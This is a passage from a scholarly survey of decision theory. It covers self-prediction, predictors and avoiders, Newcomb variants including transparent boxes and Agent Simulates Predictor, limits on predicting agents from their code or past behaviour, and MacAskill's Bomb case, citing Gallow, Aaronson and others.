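Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the assumption of logical omniscience and define rationality for an agent that faces a long series of decisions. The agent considers hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably deliver the high rewards promised. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 bill and promises a reward of 10. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis, and each test yields the promised reward. A prediction that the $10 bill pays nothing therefore cannot persist by keeping the agent from ever taking the bill. The limitation is that the theory applies to what an agent learns over many decisions, whereas the proof-searching agent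 was supposed to get a single decision right.

Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions that many models of knowledge and belief share. These are that agents believe whatever is provable, believe what follows from their beliefs, and, if they believe something, believe that they believe it. If an agent can also form statements about its own beliefs, like L in the proof above, Löb's theorem follows. Standard logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent then knows "if I know P, then P" for every P, so by Löb's theorem it knows every P, including contradictions.

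The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this result and would block the argument for taking the $5 bill. But an agent that knew by some other means that it would take the $5 bill would still need a way to work out what the $10 bill is worth.

Philosophers call a conditional whose first half is impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the lack of a theory of these conditionals, which Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats as one of the main challenges for functional decision theory. A good theory would let an agent prove that it will take the $10 bill and still conclude that the other bill is worth $5.

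In the most recent work, agents mostly learn about themselves as they learn about everything else, as do Self-AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Wyeth and colleagues compare Self-AIXI to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. Such an agent does not need to prove anything about its choice. But if it becomes nearly certain that it will take the $5 bill, its estimate for the $10 bill rests on actions it hardly ever takes, and it needs good initial beliefs or some exploration to get that estimate right.

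## How far another party can know an agent's choice

The chicken rule limits what an agent can prove about its own choice, but it does not hide the choice from an observer who assumes that PA is sound. Michael Scriven, by contrast, argued that in a special kind of case a person, or a suitably built robot, could make a choice that nobody could predict, however much they knew and however well they could calculate.

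### The predictor and the avoider

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, call the two parties in Scriven's argument the predictor and the avoider, who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. This is easy if the predictor announces its forecast. If the forecast is secret, an avoider with the same information can repeat the calculation, including any last-minute reversal, and act against the result.

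The argument works only if both the predictor and the avoider can finish calculating, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor was too slow, and an avoider that runs out of time never learns the forecast, so it cannot act against it. Lewis and Richardson find no reason to accept the premise, because the amount of calculation each party needs depends on how much the other does.

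Suppose the predictor and the avoider each work by running the other's entire calculation, and each then needs 10 more steps to use the result. If the avoider has A steps and the predictor has P, the predictor finishes only if P is at least A + 10, and the avoider finishes only if A is at least P + 10. These conditions can't both hold, so at most one party can finish.

| Avoider's steps | Predictor's steps | Who finishes | Result |
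|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | Only the predictor | The forecast is correct |
| 1,020 | 1,010 | Only the avoider | The predictor can only guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | Both can only guess |

Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. The first is that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough calculation steps, and for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough. The second is that some predictor and some avoider could both have enough against each other. The first is true, but the second does not follow from it. They compare the premise to the assumption that two rival countries can always find a pair of armament levels that satisfies both.

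Scriven wanted to show that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson grant only that each predictor could meet some avoider that defeats it, much as every prediction method fails on some version of the program Contrary.

Scriven could try to do without the premise by supposing that the avoider can calculate without limit and put off its choice until the predictor has finished or given up. Such an avoider would be unpredictable. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and if each waits for the other, neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider could have any finite limit, however high, but not that it could calculate forever. They seem right about any agent that has to choose by a deadline.

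Their reply leaves an agent with some protection, since a predictor that has to run the agent's whole calculation needs at least as many steps as the agent. But a predictor may not have to run the whole calculation. For example, it can predict a program whose only instruction is "defect" without simulating it.

### Sealed predictions

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that the limits on self-prediction should not comfort anyone worried about being predictable, because these limits cannot stop one agent from predicting another. The predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent it predicts. For example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps on inputs of length n can simulate any program that takes n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem rules out only simulations that take significantly fewer steps than the original.

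Alice must not tell Bob her forecast before he acts, because he could then defy it. But she can put it in a sealed envelope for him to open afterwards, or she can send it to him encrypted, using a method that prevents her from changing it later, and give him the key once he has chosen. Bob then has proof that she knew what he would do. Aaronson suspects that repeated demonstrations of this kind would change Bob's view of himself as much as knowing the forecasts in advance would.

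The self-reference argument does not apply to a sealed forecast, because Bob's choice does not depend on the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant similarly conclude that if an agent would act against a forecast, a predictor must either be inaccurate or hide the forecast from the agent. Sealing the forecast is not enough if Bob has more computing power than Alice and knows her method, because he could then work out what she wrote without opening the envelope.

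Aaronson thinks the serious obstacle to predicting a human being's choice is physical, because a predictor would have to gather enough information about the person's brain without destroying it. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics states that no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson treats whether this matters for predicting what a brain will do as an open scientific question. An ordinary computer program doesn't raise this problem, since anyone with access to its code can copy it exactly.

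In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell defends the claim that if agents are free to choose, it will not always be possible to predict what they will do, even with full information and even if they never choose at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's view in that it allows many accurate predictions about choices an agent is still making, but stronger in that it covers predictions by other people.

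Askell's example is a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy when they have not seen its forecast. Bob is a rebel who refuses to do anything that a forecast rates at least 50% likely and does anything it rates less likely. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its forecast. Askell uses a version of the diagonal argument to show that if Bob always does the opposite of the forecast he receives, and someone can give him the machine's forecast, the machine's method cannot be accurate for every process. She thinks it implausible that Bob would be unable to rebel or that the equipment would break down every time, so she accepts that prediction has a limit. This does not trouble her much, because in these cases the forecast helps to cause the action.

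Once the machine has given its answer, the researchers can predict that Bob will do the opposite, and their forecast will hold as long as they don't show it to him. The example therefore shows that a forecaster cannot always be right about an agent that receives its forecast, but it does not show that the agent's choice is hidden from everyone.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the cases so far, an agent that could work out the forecast used it to defeat the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the same ability can cost the agent nearly a million dollars. Gary Drescher described a version, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The predictor knows only that the agent follows updateless decision theory and has a great deal of computing power, and it does not simulate the agent in detail.

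The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it has forecast. The agent then treats the forecast as independent of its own choice. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because it knows that any agent of this kind will simulate it and then take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that could not run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1 million.

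Slepnev turned this into a problem about agents that search for proofs. In one version, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound. The agent uses PA, but it can search through much longer proofs. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

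The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it step by step in a proof that the agent is able to find. There are two possibilities:

- If the predictor has filled the opaque box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof in its first search and takes both.
- If the predictor has left the box empty, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and that taking one yields nothing. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes both.

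The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this by going through the same two cases, so it leaves the box empty. Its proof takes far fewer steps than the agent's own search, so a predictor can succeed with less computation than the agent it predicts.

The result changes if the two parties exchange axioms. Suppose the predictor searches through the proofs of PA until it finds one that settles the agent's choice, and the agent searches through proofs in ZFC up to some fixed length. The agent may now be unable to follow the predictor's whole search. But ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the agent can give a short proof that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, and therefore that taking one box yields $1,000,000. The agent finds this proof and, having found no proof that it can get $1,001,000, takes one box. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove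 its outcome, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box and fills the box.

The agent that trusts the predictor thus earns $999,000 more than the one that checks the predictor's work. The second agent concludes that one-boxing yields nothing because it has already computed the forecast, not because it doubts the predictor. Doubt might have justified taking both boxes, since PA cannot prove ZFC consistent and the agent therefore has no proof that the predictor is accurate. A causal decision theorist would see nothing wrong with letting the computed forecast change the choice, but updateless decision theory was supposed to prevent that.

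One remedy is for the agent to decide before it has thought long enough to compute the forecast. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski has the agent choose a policy using the early beliefs of a logical inductor, a market-like algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. At that stage, the agent still believes that the forecast will match its policy, so it chooses a policy of taking one box. Demski calls this a dirty trick that gives no insight. It also depends on the quality of the early beliefs, about which the theory of logical induction guarantees almost nothing. The agent may choose a bad policy if it stops thinking too soon, and it ends up with the empty box if it thinks for too long.

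### Learning an agent's rule from its code

The predictor in Drescher's problem already knows which decision theory the agent follows. Someone who has only the agent's code would first have to work that out, and no general method can do it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that this is true of any property that some but not all programs have and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Agreeing with causal decision theory in every decision problem is such a property.

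No general test can determine whether an agent chooses what causal decision theory recommends, because such a test would solve the halting problem. For any program M and input W, one can write an agent that runs M on W and, if M stops, chooses what the theory recommends. This agent makes the recommended choice only if M stops, so the test would determine whether M stops on W, which no method can do in every case.

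A deadline for each choice would not help. Suppose we number the possible decision problems and write another agent that runs M on W for n steps when it faces problem n. The agent follows causal decision theory if M has not stopped by then, and otherwise picks an option that the theory rejects. This agent always makes a choice, but it agrees with the theory in every problem only if M never stops. Testing the agent on particular problems could never confirm that it always agrees, since the first disagreement might come in the next problem.

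Despite Rice's theorem, an outsider can learn a good deal about an agent. The theorem applies to methods that must give the right answer for every program, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. Programmers can even write an agent so that its rule is easy to prove. The theorem is also about programs' outputs, so it does not apply to questions about their text, such as whether the code contains a given line.

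The theorem also has little bearing on single choices. An outsider may be able to learn what an agent will choose in one case by running its program, without learning whether the agent would follow the same rule in other cases.

### Learning from past behaviour

An outsider who can't see an agent's code may have only a record of its past choices. Any finite record fits endlessly many rules, because a program could store those choices in a table and follow any rule in other cases. Even the familiar decision theories can be hard to tell apart, because their recommendations depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may follow causal decision theory, or it may follow evidential decision theory and think the predictor is right only half the time. An agent that takes one box but smokes in the smoking lesion problem may follow functional decision theory,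 or it may follow evidential decision theory and have noticed its own urge to smoke.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well an outsider can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from a record of its behaviour in another. Their assumptions are favourable to the outsider, who knows what the agent is trying to maximize and has seen the results of each available decision in the original environment. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its causal model of the world. It is also "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

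In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the environment where the outsider observes the system, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment A, and half do well on B. The system then moves to a clinic where another drug brings every patient's blood pressure to that level.

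The data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level. They might all do well or all do badly on either treatment, so treatment A could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment B for 20% to 80%. A grounded system might believe that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points or that B is better by as much as 40. Either belief fits everything the outsider has seen, so the outsider cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

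Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the outsider can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the outsider can rule out all but one. They prove an exact condition for weak predictability when the change in the environment sets some variables to known values. In the medical case, the outsider could predict the choice if the new level of blood pressure had been more common before the change. Suppose 90% of patients already had it, with the same treatment results. Treatment A would then work for at least 90% of patients in the new clinic and B for at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so any grounded system would choose A.

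Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further, if the agent is grounded in all of them. But if the agent learns that something about a set of variables will change, and nobody knows how, the outsider cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an outsider cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

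These bounds concern uncertainty about the agent's model of the world. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility by working out the effects of its decisions, as a causal agent does. An outsider who did not know whether the agent was causal or evidential might rule out even less. But the bounds also assume that the outsider knows nothing about how the agent works inside, and access to its code could remove much of the uncertainty.

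### Programs that try to respond optimally

In a game, each player may have to predict an opponent that is also trying to predict it. The economists Ken Binmore and Luca Anderlini studied this problem for players that are programs, each of which receives the other's complete text before choosing an action. They asked whether any program could make the best response to every possible opponent. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) gives an accessible account of the results.

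If each program simply runs the other, neither stops. The rules of an ordinary game do not cover this, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which counts as the player's choice if its program never stops or gives meaningless output. Whether a perfect responder exists depends on these defaults.

Suppose that two players each use a program to choose *a* or *b*. Both do best by making the same choice, but one prefers that they both choose *a* and the other that they both choose *b*. If a program never stops, its choice defaults to *b*. Either player can then use a perfect responder, a program that makes the best response to any opponent, by having it run the opponent's program and copy its choice. If the opponent's program never stops, the copying program never stops either, so both count as choosing *b*. In Rubinstein's generalization of this result, a perfect responder exists for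 each player whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

In other games, no program can be a perfect responder. Rubinstein's example has the following payoffs, with the row player's first and a default of *b* for both players:

| | Opponent chooses *a* | Opponent chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Choose *a* | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Choose *b* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Choose *c* | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The row player's best response is *a* if the opponent chooses *a*, and *c* if the opponent chooses *b*. But an opponent can run the row player's program and choose *b* if the result is *a*, and *a* if the result is *c*. If the program stops with *a* or *c*, that answer is therefore wrong. If it never stops, the row player counts as choosing *b*, which is never the best response.

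This opponent is an avoider of the kind Lewis and Richardson considered, with no limit on how long it can calculate. The result rules out a program that responds perfectly to every opponent in every game, but most opponents are not built to frustrate the program they face, so it bears more on an ideal of rationality than on everyday prediction. Rubinstein doubts that such results explain much about the limits of real decision makers. He thinks ordinary limits on time, program size and observation cause the more interesting difficulties.

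### Rational players who learn only from observation

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtain a different impossibility result that does not depend on computing power. Their players cannot read each other's code and do not know exactly what the other wants. They can only watch each other play the same game repeatedly.

In the example, a version of Matching Pennies, B buys A an ice cream cone if both players show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, so A expects tails on the eleventh day and plans to show tails as well. But if B is good at predicting A, B foresees this and shows heads, and A's forecast is wrong.

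If both players are to predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random, and the other must know the probabilities. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility. Suppose B thinks there is a probability of 0.127 that A will show heads. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake),

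where u gives B's utility for each outcome. By the eleventh day, only finitely many histories of play are possible, so there are only finitely many forecasts that B could have made. If B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly for one of these forecasts is zero. The same is true on every other day. B therefore almost certainly has a strict preference, as does A, and at least one of them is making a bad forecast.

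This version of the argument assumes that the players care only about the current day. Foster and Young prove a theorem for players who also care about the future, which is harder because patient players can follow complicated strategies without randomizing. The theorem has several assumptions:

- Two players repeatedly play a game with finitely many actions. The game is close to one in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in that original game, every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.
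- Before play starts, small random amounts change each payoff. The players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- Both players maximize their expected utility exactly, given their forecasts, and they value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- They learn only from the actions they observe, though they may use any learning rule and start with any beliefs.

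If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error of a player's forecasts shrink to zero over time, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. When the opponent randomizes, the player needs to forecast only the probabilities of the possible actions, not which one will occur.

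The theorem does not imply that an outside observer would fail to predict the players. Foster and Young note that average behaviour may be quite regular even when the players cannot predict each other. In Matching Pennies, for example, if each player always responds to the other's past frequencies, the overall proportions of heads and tails converge to their equilibrium values. An observer could forecast these proportions well, and the forecasts would not change anyone's behaviour because the observer is not playing.

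The result also depends on the players not knowing each other's payoffs and on their maximizing exactly. The first condition does not hold for Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, which have each other's programs and use a reflective oracle to predict each other correctly. Most real agents could not meet the second condition. A player willing to randomize between two almost equally good actions would not need the exact tie that Foster and Young show to be so improbable.

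### What a Newcomb predictor needs to know

Newcomb's predictor has a much easier task than the players in these games. It only has to predict whether the agent will take one box or two, without modelling everything about the agent, identifying its decision theory or forecasting a long series of choices. It gains nothing from announcing its prediction. The agent is not trying to make the predictor fail, and an agent that intends to take one box wants the predictor to know.

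Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor is possible with existing technology. It would look for statistical patterns in people and their histories, such as the courses they took or the grades they got. It would not need to be very accurate, since evidential decision theory recommends taking one box even when the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. Simple programs can do much better than that at other tasks. Aaronson wrote one that asked people to keep pressing either of two keys in any order they liked, and guessed the next key from the patterns in what they had typed so far. It was right about 70% of the time.

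Neal thinks that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could achieve near-perfect accuracy with people only by simulating their thoughts. On some views of consciousness, such a simulation would be conscious, so a person deciding could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. A simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. Aaronson calls predicting someone's choice in the problem "you-complete", meaning that it is as hard as predicting anything else the person might do.

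How much a predictor needs to know about an agent depends on how the agent decides. Someone who is torn between the arguments might be swayed by a chance memory or remark, and a predictor might have to reproduce much of their thinking. But someone who settled on one-boxing years ago will probably take one box whatever else is on their mind. A predictor could be almost certain of that choice even if it could not guess what the person will have for lunch. For a program that applies a simple rule, the predictor may need to know only the rule and how the program represents the problem.

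An agent could make itself harder to predict by tying its choice to something the predictor cannot work out, such as a digit from a very long calculation. In Newcomb's problem, it would get less money this way than if it predictably took one box. If the predictor could only guess, and guessed one-boxing half the time, an agent that took one box half the time would get $500,500 on average. An agent that the predictor could recognize as a one-boxer would get $1 million.

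## Predictions shown to the agent before it chooses

A sealed forecast cannot affect the choice it predicts. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Gibbard and Harper also discussed, the agent sees the result of the forecast before it chooses. One box holds $1,000 as before, and the agent can see whether the other holds $1,000,000 or nothing. It may still take the second box alone or both.

What each of the agent's four possible policies earns depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts.

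### Two rules for filling the box

Under what we can call the outright rule, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box. Schwarz describes the problem this way in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills the box if it expects that the agent would take one box on seeing the million, as in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). If the predictor never errs, the possible outcomes are as follows:

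| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Outright rule | Full-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box, $1,000,000 | Full box, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box, $1,000 | Empty box, $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full box, $1,000,000, or empty box, $1,000 | Full box, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | None | Empty box, $0 |

The column for the outright rule is filled in by checking, for a full box and then for an empty one, whether the agent would do what the predictor expected. An agent that always takes one box can't face an empty box, because that would mean the predictor had wrongly expected it to take both. An agent that takes one box only if the box is full makes either forecast true. An agent that takes one box only if the box is empty makes either forecast false, as the program Contrary does. A probabilistic forecast could be true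 of this last agent, but the box it sees is either full or empty, and in each case it does the opposite of what the box shows was predicted.

Allowing the predictor a few errors does not help. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a contrary agent falsifies even the claim that the predictor is right 99% of the time. They note that one philosopher dealt with this by forbidding such policies, but they prefer the full-box rule, which allows any policy. Under that rule, a contrary agent finds the box empty and leaves with nothing, but the forecast is still correct because it covered only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

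MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to explain why this repair works. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and the arrows may not form a loop. A "mechanised" graph also has a variable for whatever determines each ordinary variable, so the agent's policy and its decision appear separately. With transparent boxes, an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the contents. Under the outright rule, the prediction also depends on the decision, so the arrows form a loop. Under the full-box rule, the prediction depends on the policy, and the decision depends on both the policy and the prediction. No arrow leads back to the policy, so any policy is compatible with any level of accuracy. They recommend this as a general principle for stating such problems.

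Suppose that a predictor using the full-box rule is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. The average winnings are then:

| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Always take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Always take both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

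The best policy earns $10 more than always taking one box, because the agent collects the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty. The agent loses no money by doing this, since its response to an empty box doesn't affect the forecast.

### Steering an agent by showing it a forecast

Under the outright rule, if the agent follows the same policy and takes one box only when it sees the million, the predictor will be right whether or not it fills the box. A predictor that had to supply the money would leave the box empty, save $1,000,000 and still be right. The agent can prevent this by being willing to take one box even when it is empty. An empty box would then make the prediction false, so a predictor that never errs has to fill it, and the agent gets the million.

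*Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) describes a similar case, in which your fairy godmother has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and has left a cake in that city. Causal decision theory tells you to go wherever you think you are more likely to go, since the cake is probably there. The godmother keeps her prediction to herself, but if she announced it, a causal agent would go to the city she named to get the cake. She could therefore send the agent to either city and still be right. In Death in Damascus, the man wants to avoid the city Death predicts, so if Death announced a prediction, the man would go to the other city and the prediction would be wrong.

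The agent need not want to match the forecast. Suppose a cook serves only dishes it predicts a diner will eat. The cook can serve anything to a diner who eats whatever arrives, but a cook that predicts accurately never serves liver to a diner who would refuse it. The diner's willingness to refuse protects them even though they never have to do it. The supplier of proofs in Slepnev's example had the same power as the cook.

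If a forecaster tells an agent its forecasts, a perfect record is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the agent. The forecaster may know only that the agent acts as forecast, and may be choosing among forecasts that would each come true once announced.

### What to do on seeing the million

Suppose an agent sees the million, and the predictor uses the full-box rule and is right 99% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and nothing the agent does will empty the box. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque, but here it also recommends taking both, because the agent already knows what the box contains and its choice is no longer evidence about that. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box.

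MacDermott and colleagues express the difference in three formulas, where U is the payoff, D the decision, O what the agent has observed, and R its decision rule, or policy. The vertical bar means "given", and "do" means setting a variable from outside, which changes only what that variable influences.

- Evidential: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- Causal: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- Functional: E[U | do(R = r)]

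The functional formula leaves out the observation, so the agent evaluates a policy as if it had not yet looked. This makes the theory updateless. The formula also uses a graph in which setting the policy changes every copy or simulation of the agent's decision procedure, whereas the causal formula uses ordinary physical causes. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features by constructing versions of each theory with and without updating:

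| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Functional, updating | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

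The column for transparent boxes depends only on whether the theory updates on what the agent sees. Even a causal theory recommends leaving the $1,000 if it evaluates policies without updating. But if the agent evaluates policies given that the box is full, it will prefer one that takes both boxes.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers earn far more on average, $990,010 compared with $11,000 for two-boxers. One-boxers have long asked causal decision theorists why they aren't rich, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the question now applies to evidential decision theorists too. Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on how we measure success. Among agents who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with more, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. One-boxers do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the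 million.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would count this. But which agent the engineer should build would depend on the surroundings, since someone might give functional agents bad options and causal agents good ones. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that writers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander measures a theory by what a population would gain if everyone in it had to follow that theory, for example because of their education. This makes the disagreement over the transparent boxes precise but does not resolve it, since the measure favours one-boxing if the education comes before the forecast and two-boxing if it comes afterwards.

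### Considering an act that the evidence rules out

If a predictor using the full-box rule never errs, an agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box. Taking both then has probability zero, so an evidential agent cannot assign it a value. A causal agent can, and it prefers taking both. But then the predictor would have left the box empty, so no causal agent ever sees the million, and the theory's advice for that case is never used.

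Gallow considers a simpler case. You can have $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should still take the $100. People sometimes know that they are about to act irrationally, and this doesn't make the act rational. You should start deliberating and take seriously the possibility that you will take the $100. If you do, either the oracle was wrong or you misremember its prediction. As you become more inclined to take the $100, you gain evidence that one of these is true.

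On this account, what you know can depend on what you choose. If you take the $1, you may have known in advance that you would, but if you had taken the $100, your belief that you would take the $1 would have been false, and so not knowledge. Gallow concludes that people should not always take foreknowledge for granted while they deliberate.

An agent that sees the million can reason in the same way. When it considers taking both boxes, it supposes that a reliable predictor made a mistake, and if it does take both, it learns that the predictor did. This requires only that the agent could be wrong to trust the predictor, so it can't reason this way if the problem stipulates that errors are impossible. A functional agent instead supposes that its procedure returns "both" and that the box is therefore empty, even though it can see the million.

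Reuben Stern proposed that agents should instead hold foreknowledge fixed while they compare their options. Gallow objects with a variant in which the oracle tells you only that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this fixed, you will be $100 richer whichever sum you take, so taking the $1 looks as good as taking the $100. The objection is strong because a theory of choice should not make you indifferent between $1 and $100.

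### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

David Lewis thought that cases of foreknowledge were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for causal decision theory. By foreknowledge, Gallow means information about future events that those events themselves cause, as if an oracle could see them, whereas a Newcomb predictor works only from the past. Gallow sorts the supposed counterexamples into those that are not problems, those that are problems for a different theory, and those that repeat an old problem.

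Suppose Santa has left two wrapped gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Christopher Hitchcock's theory tells you to put the sticker on your own gift if you want the toy. Gallow replies that the sticker does not change what is inside, so you have no reason to prefer either gift. Suppose also that your sister wants you to have the toy and can pay $90 to have the sticker put on your gift. Someone who could see into both gifts would think she was wasting her money. Gallow offers this test to people who already accept causal decision theory, and it will not persuade an evidential decision theorist. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent is in the position of the person who can see into both gifts, and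 it can see that taking both boxes pays more.

The second kind includes a bet on a fair coin. A ticket costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. Some versions of causal decision theory use the coin's objective chances, so they give the ticket an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and recommend buying it. This is bad advice. Jack Spencer tried to avoid this result by arguing that the oracle's statement changes the chances. Gallow instead rejects the account of what would happen if you bought the ticket. Buying it has no effect on the coin, so you should hold the result of the toss fixed. You then expect to lose $50, and the theory recommends not buying. This works, but it requires giving up Lewis's version of causal decision theory.

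Cases of the third kind resemble Death in Damascus. You must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails, while the white coin pays nothing. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

Let q be your option-credence for flipping the black coin. If you flip it, you lose $90. If you flip the white coin, the oracle's statement was about that coin and gives no information about the black one. Flipping the black coin would then have had an expected value of (2/3) × $90 − (1/3) × $90 = $30. Overall, the expected value of flipping the black coin is −90q + 30(1 − q), or 30 − 120q. This is positive if q is below 1/4 and negative if q is above 1/4, so the theory advises against whichever coin you become confident you will flip.

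In another case, a pauper going into battle can spend their life savings on armour. They have a 90% chance of surviving with it and 10% without it, and the oracle tells them that they will survive. Gallow values survival at 100 and the savings at 10. If q is now the option-credence for buying, buying is worth 90 + 10q and not buying is worth 110 − 90q, so buying is better if q is above 1/5. As with the cake, the theory supports whichever choice the pauper becomes confident of making.

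Gallow accepts that this sensitivity to self-prediction is a fault in causal decision theory and has proposed a revision to remove it. The fault also appears with ordinary predictors, so foreknowledge is not its cause. The defence succeeds on these terms, but it shows only that an oracle adds nothing to the existing objections, which remain as strong as before.

### The Bomb case

An agent that can see the million loses only $1,000 by following the best policy. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which following the best policy kills the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take.

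A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent. If the simulated agent took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. Otherwise, it left both boxes empty. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note explaining that it expected the agent to take Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so its choice cannot affect its reputation.

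Causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking Right and paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would be no bomb. A policy of taking Left even when there is a bomb carries a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death and otherwise costs nothing, while taking Right always costs $100. An agent choosing a policy in advance to maximize expected utility would therefore choose Left unless it valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

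MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of its situation and of what each act will yield should take the act that yields most. MacAskill thinks a similar principle holds for near-certainty, so the objection would stand even if nobody should be completely certain of such things. MacAskill also argues that the recommendation depends too much on the predictor's method. Functional decision theory ignores mere statistical correlations, so if the predictor had relied on the agent's nationality, the theory would recommend paying the $100. Somewhere between a crude statistical predictor and a full simulation, a tiny change in method would have to reverse the advice.

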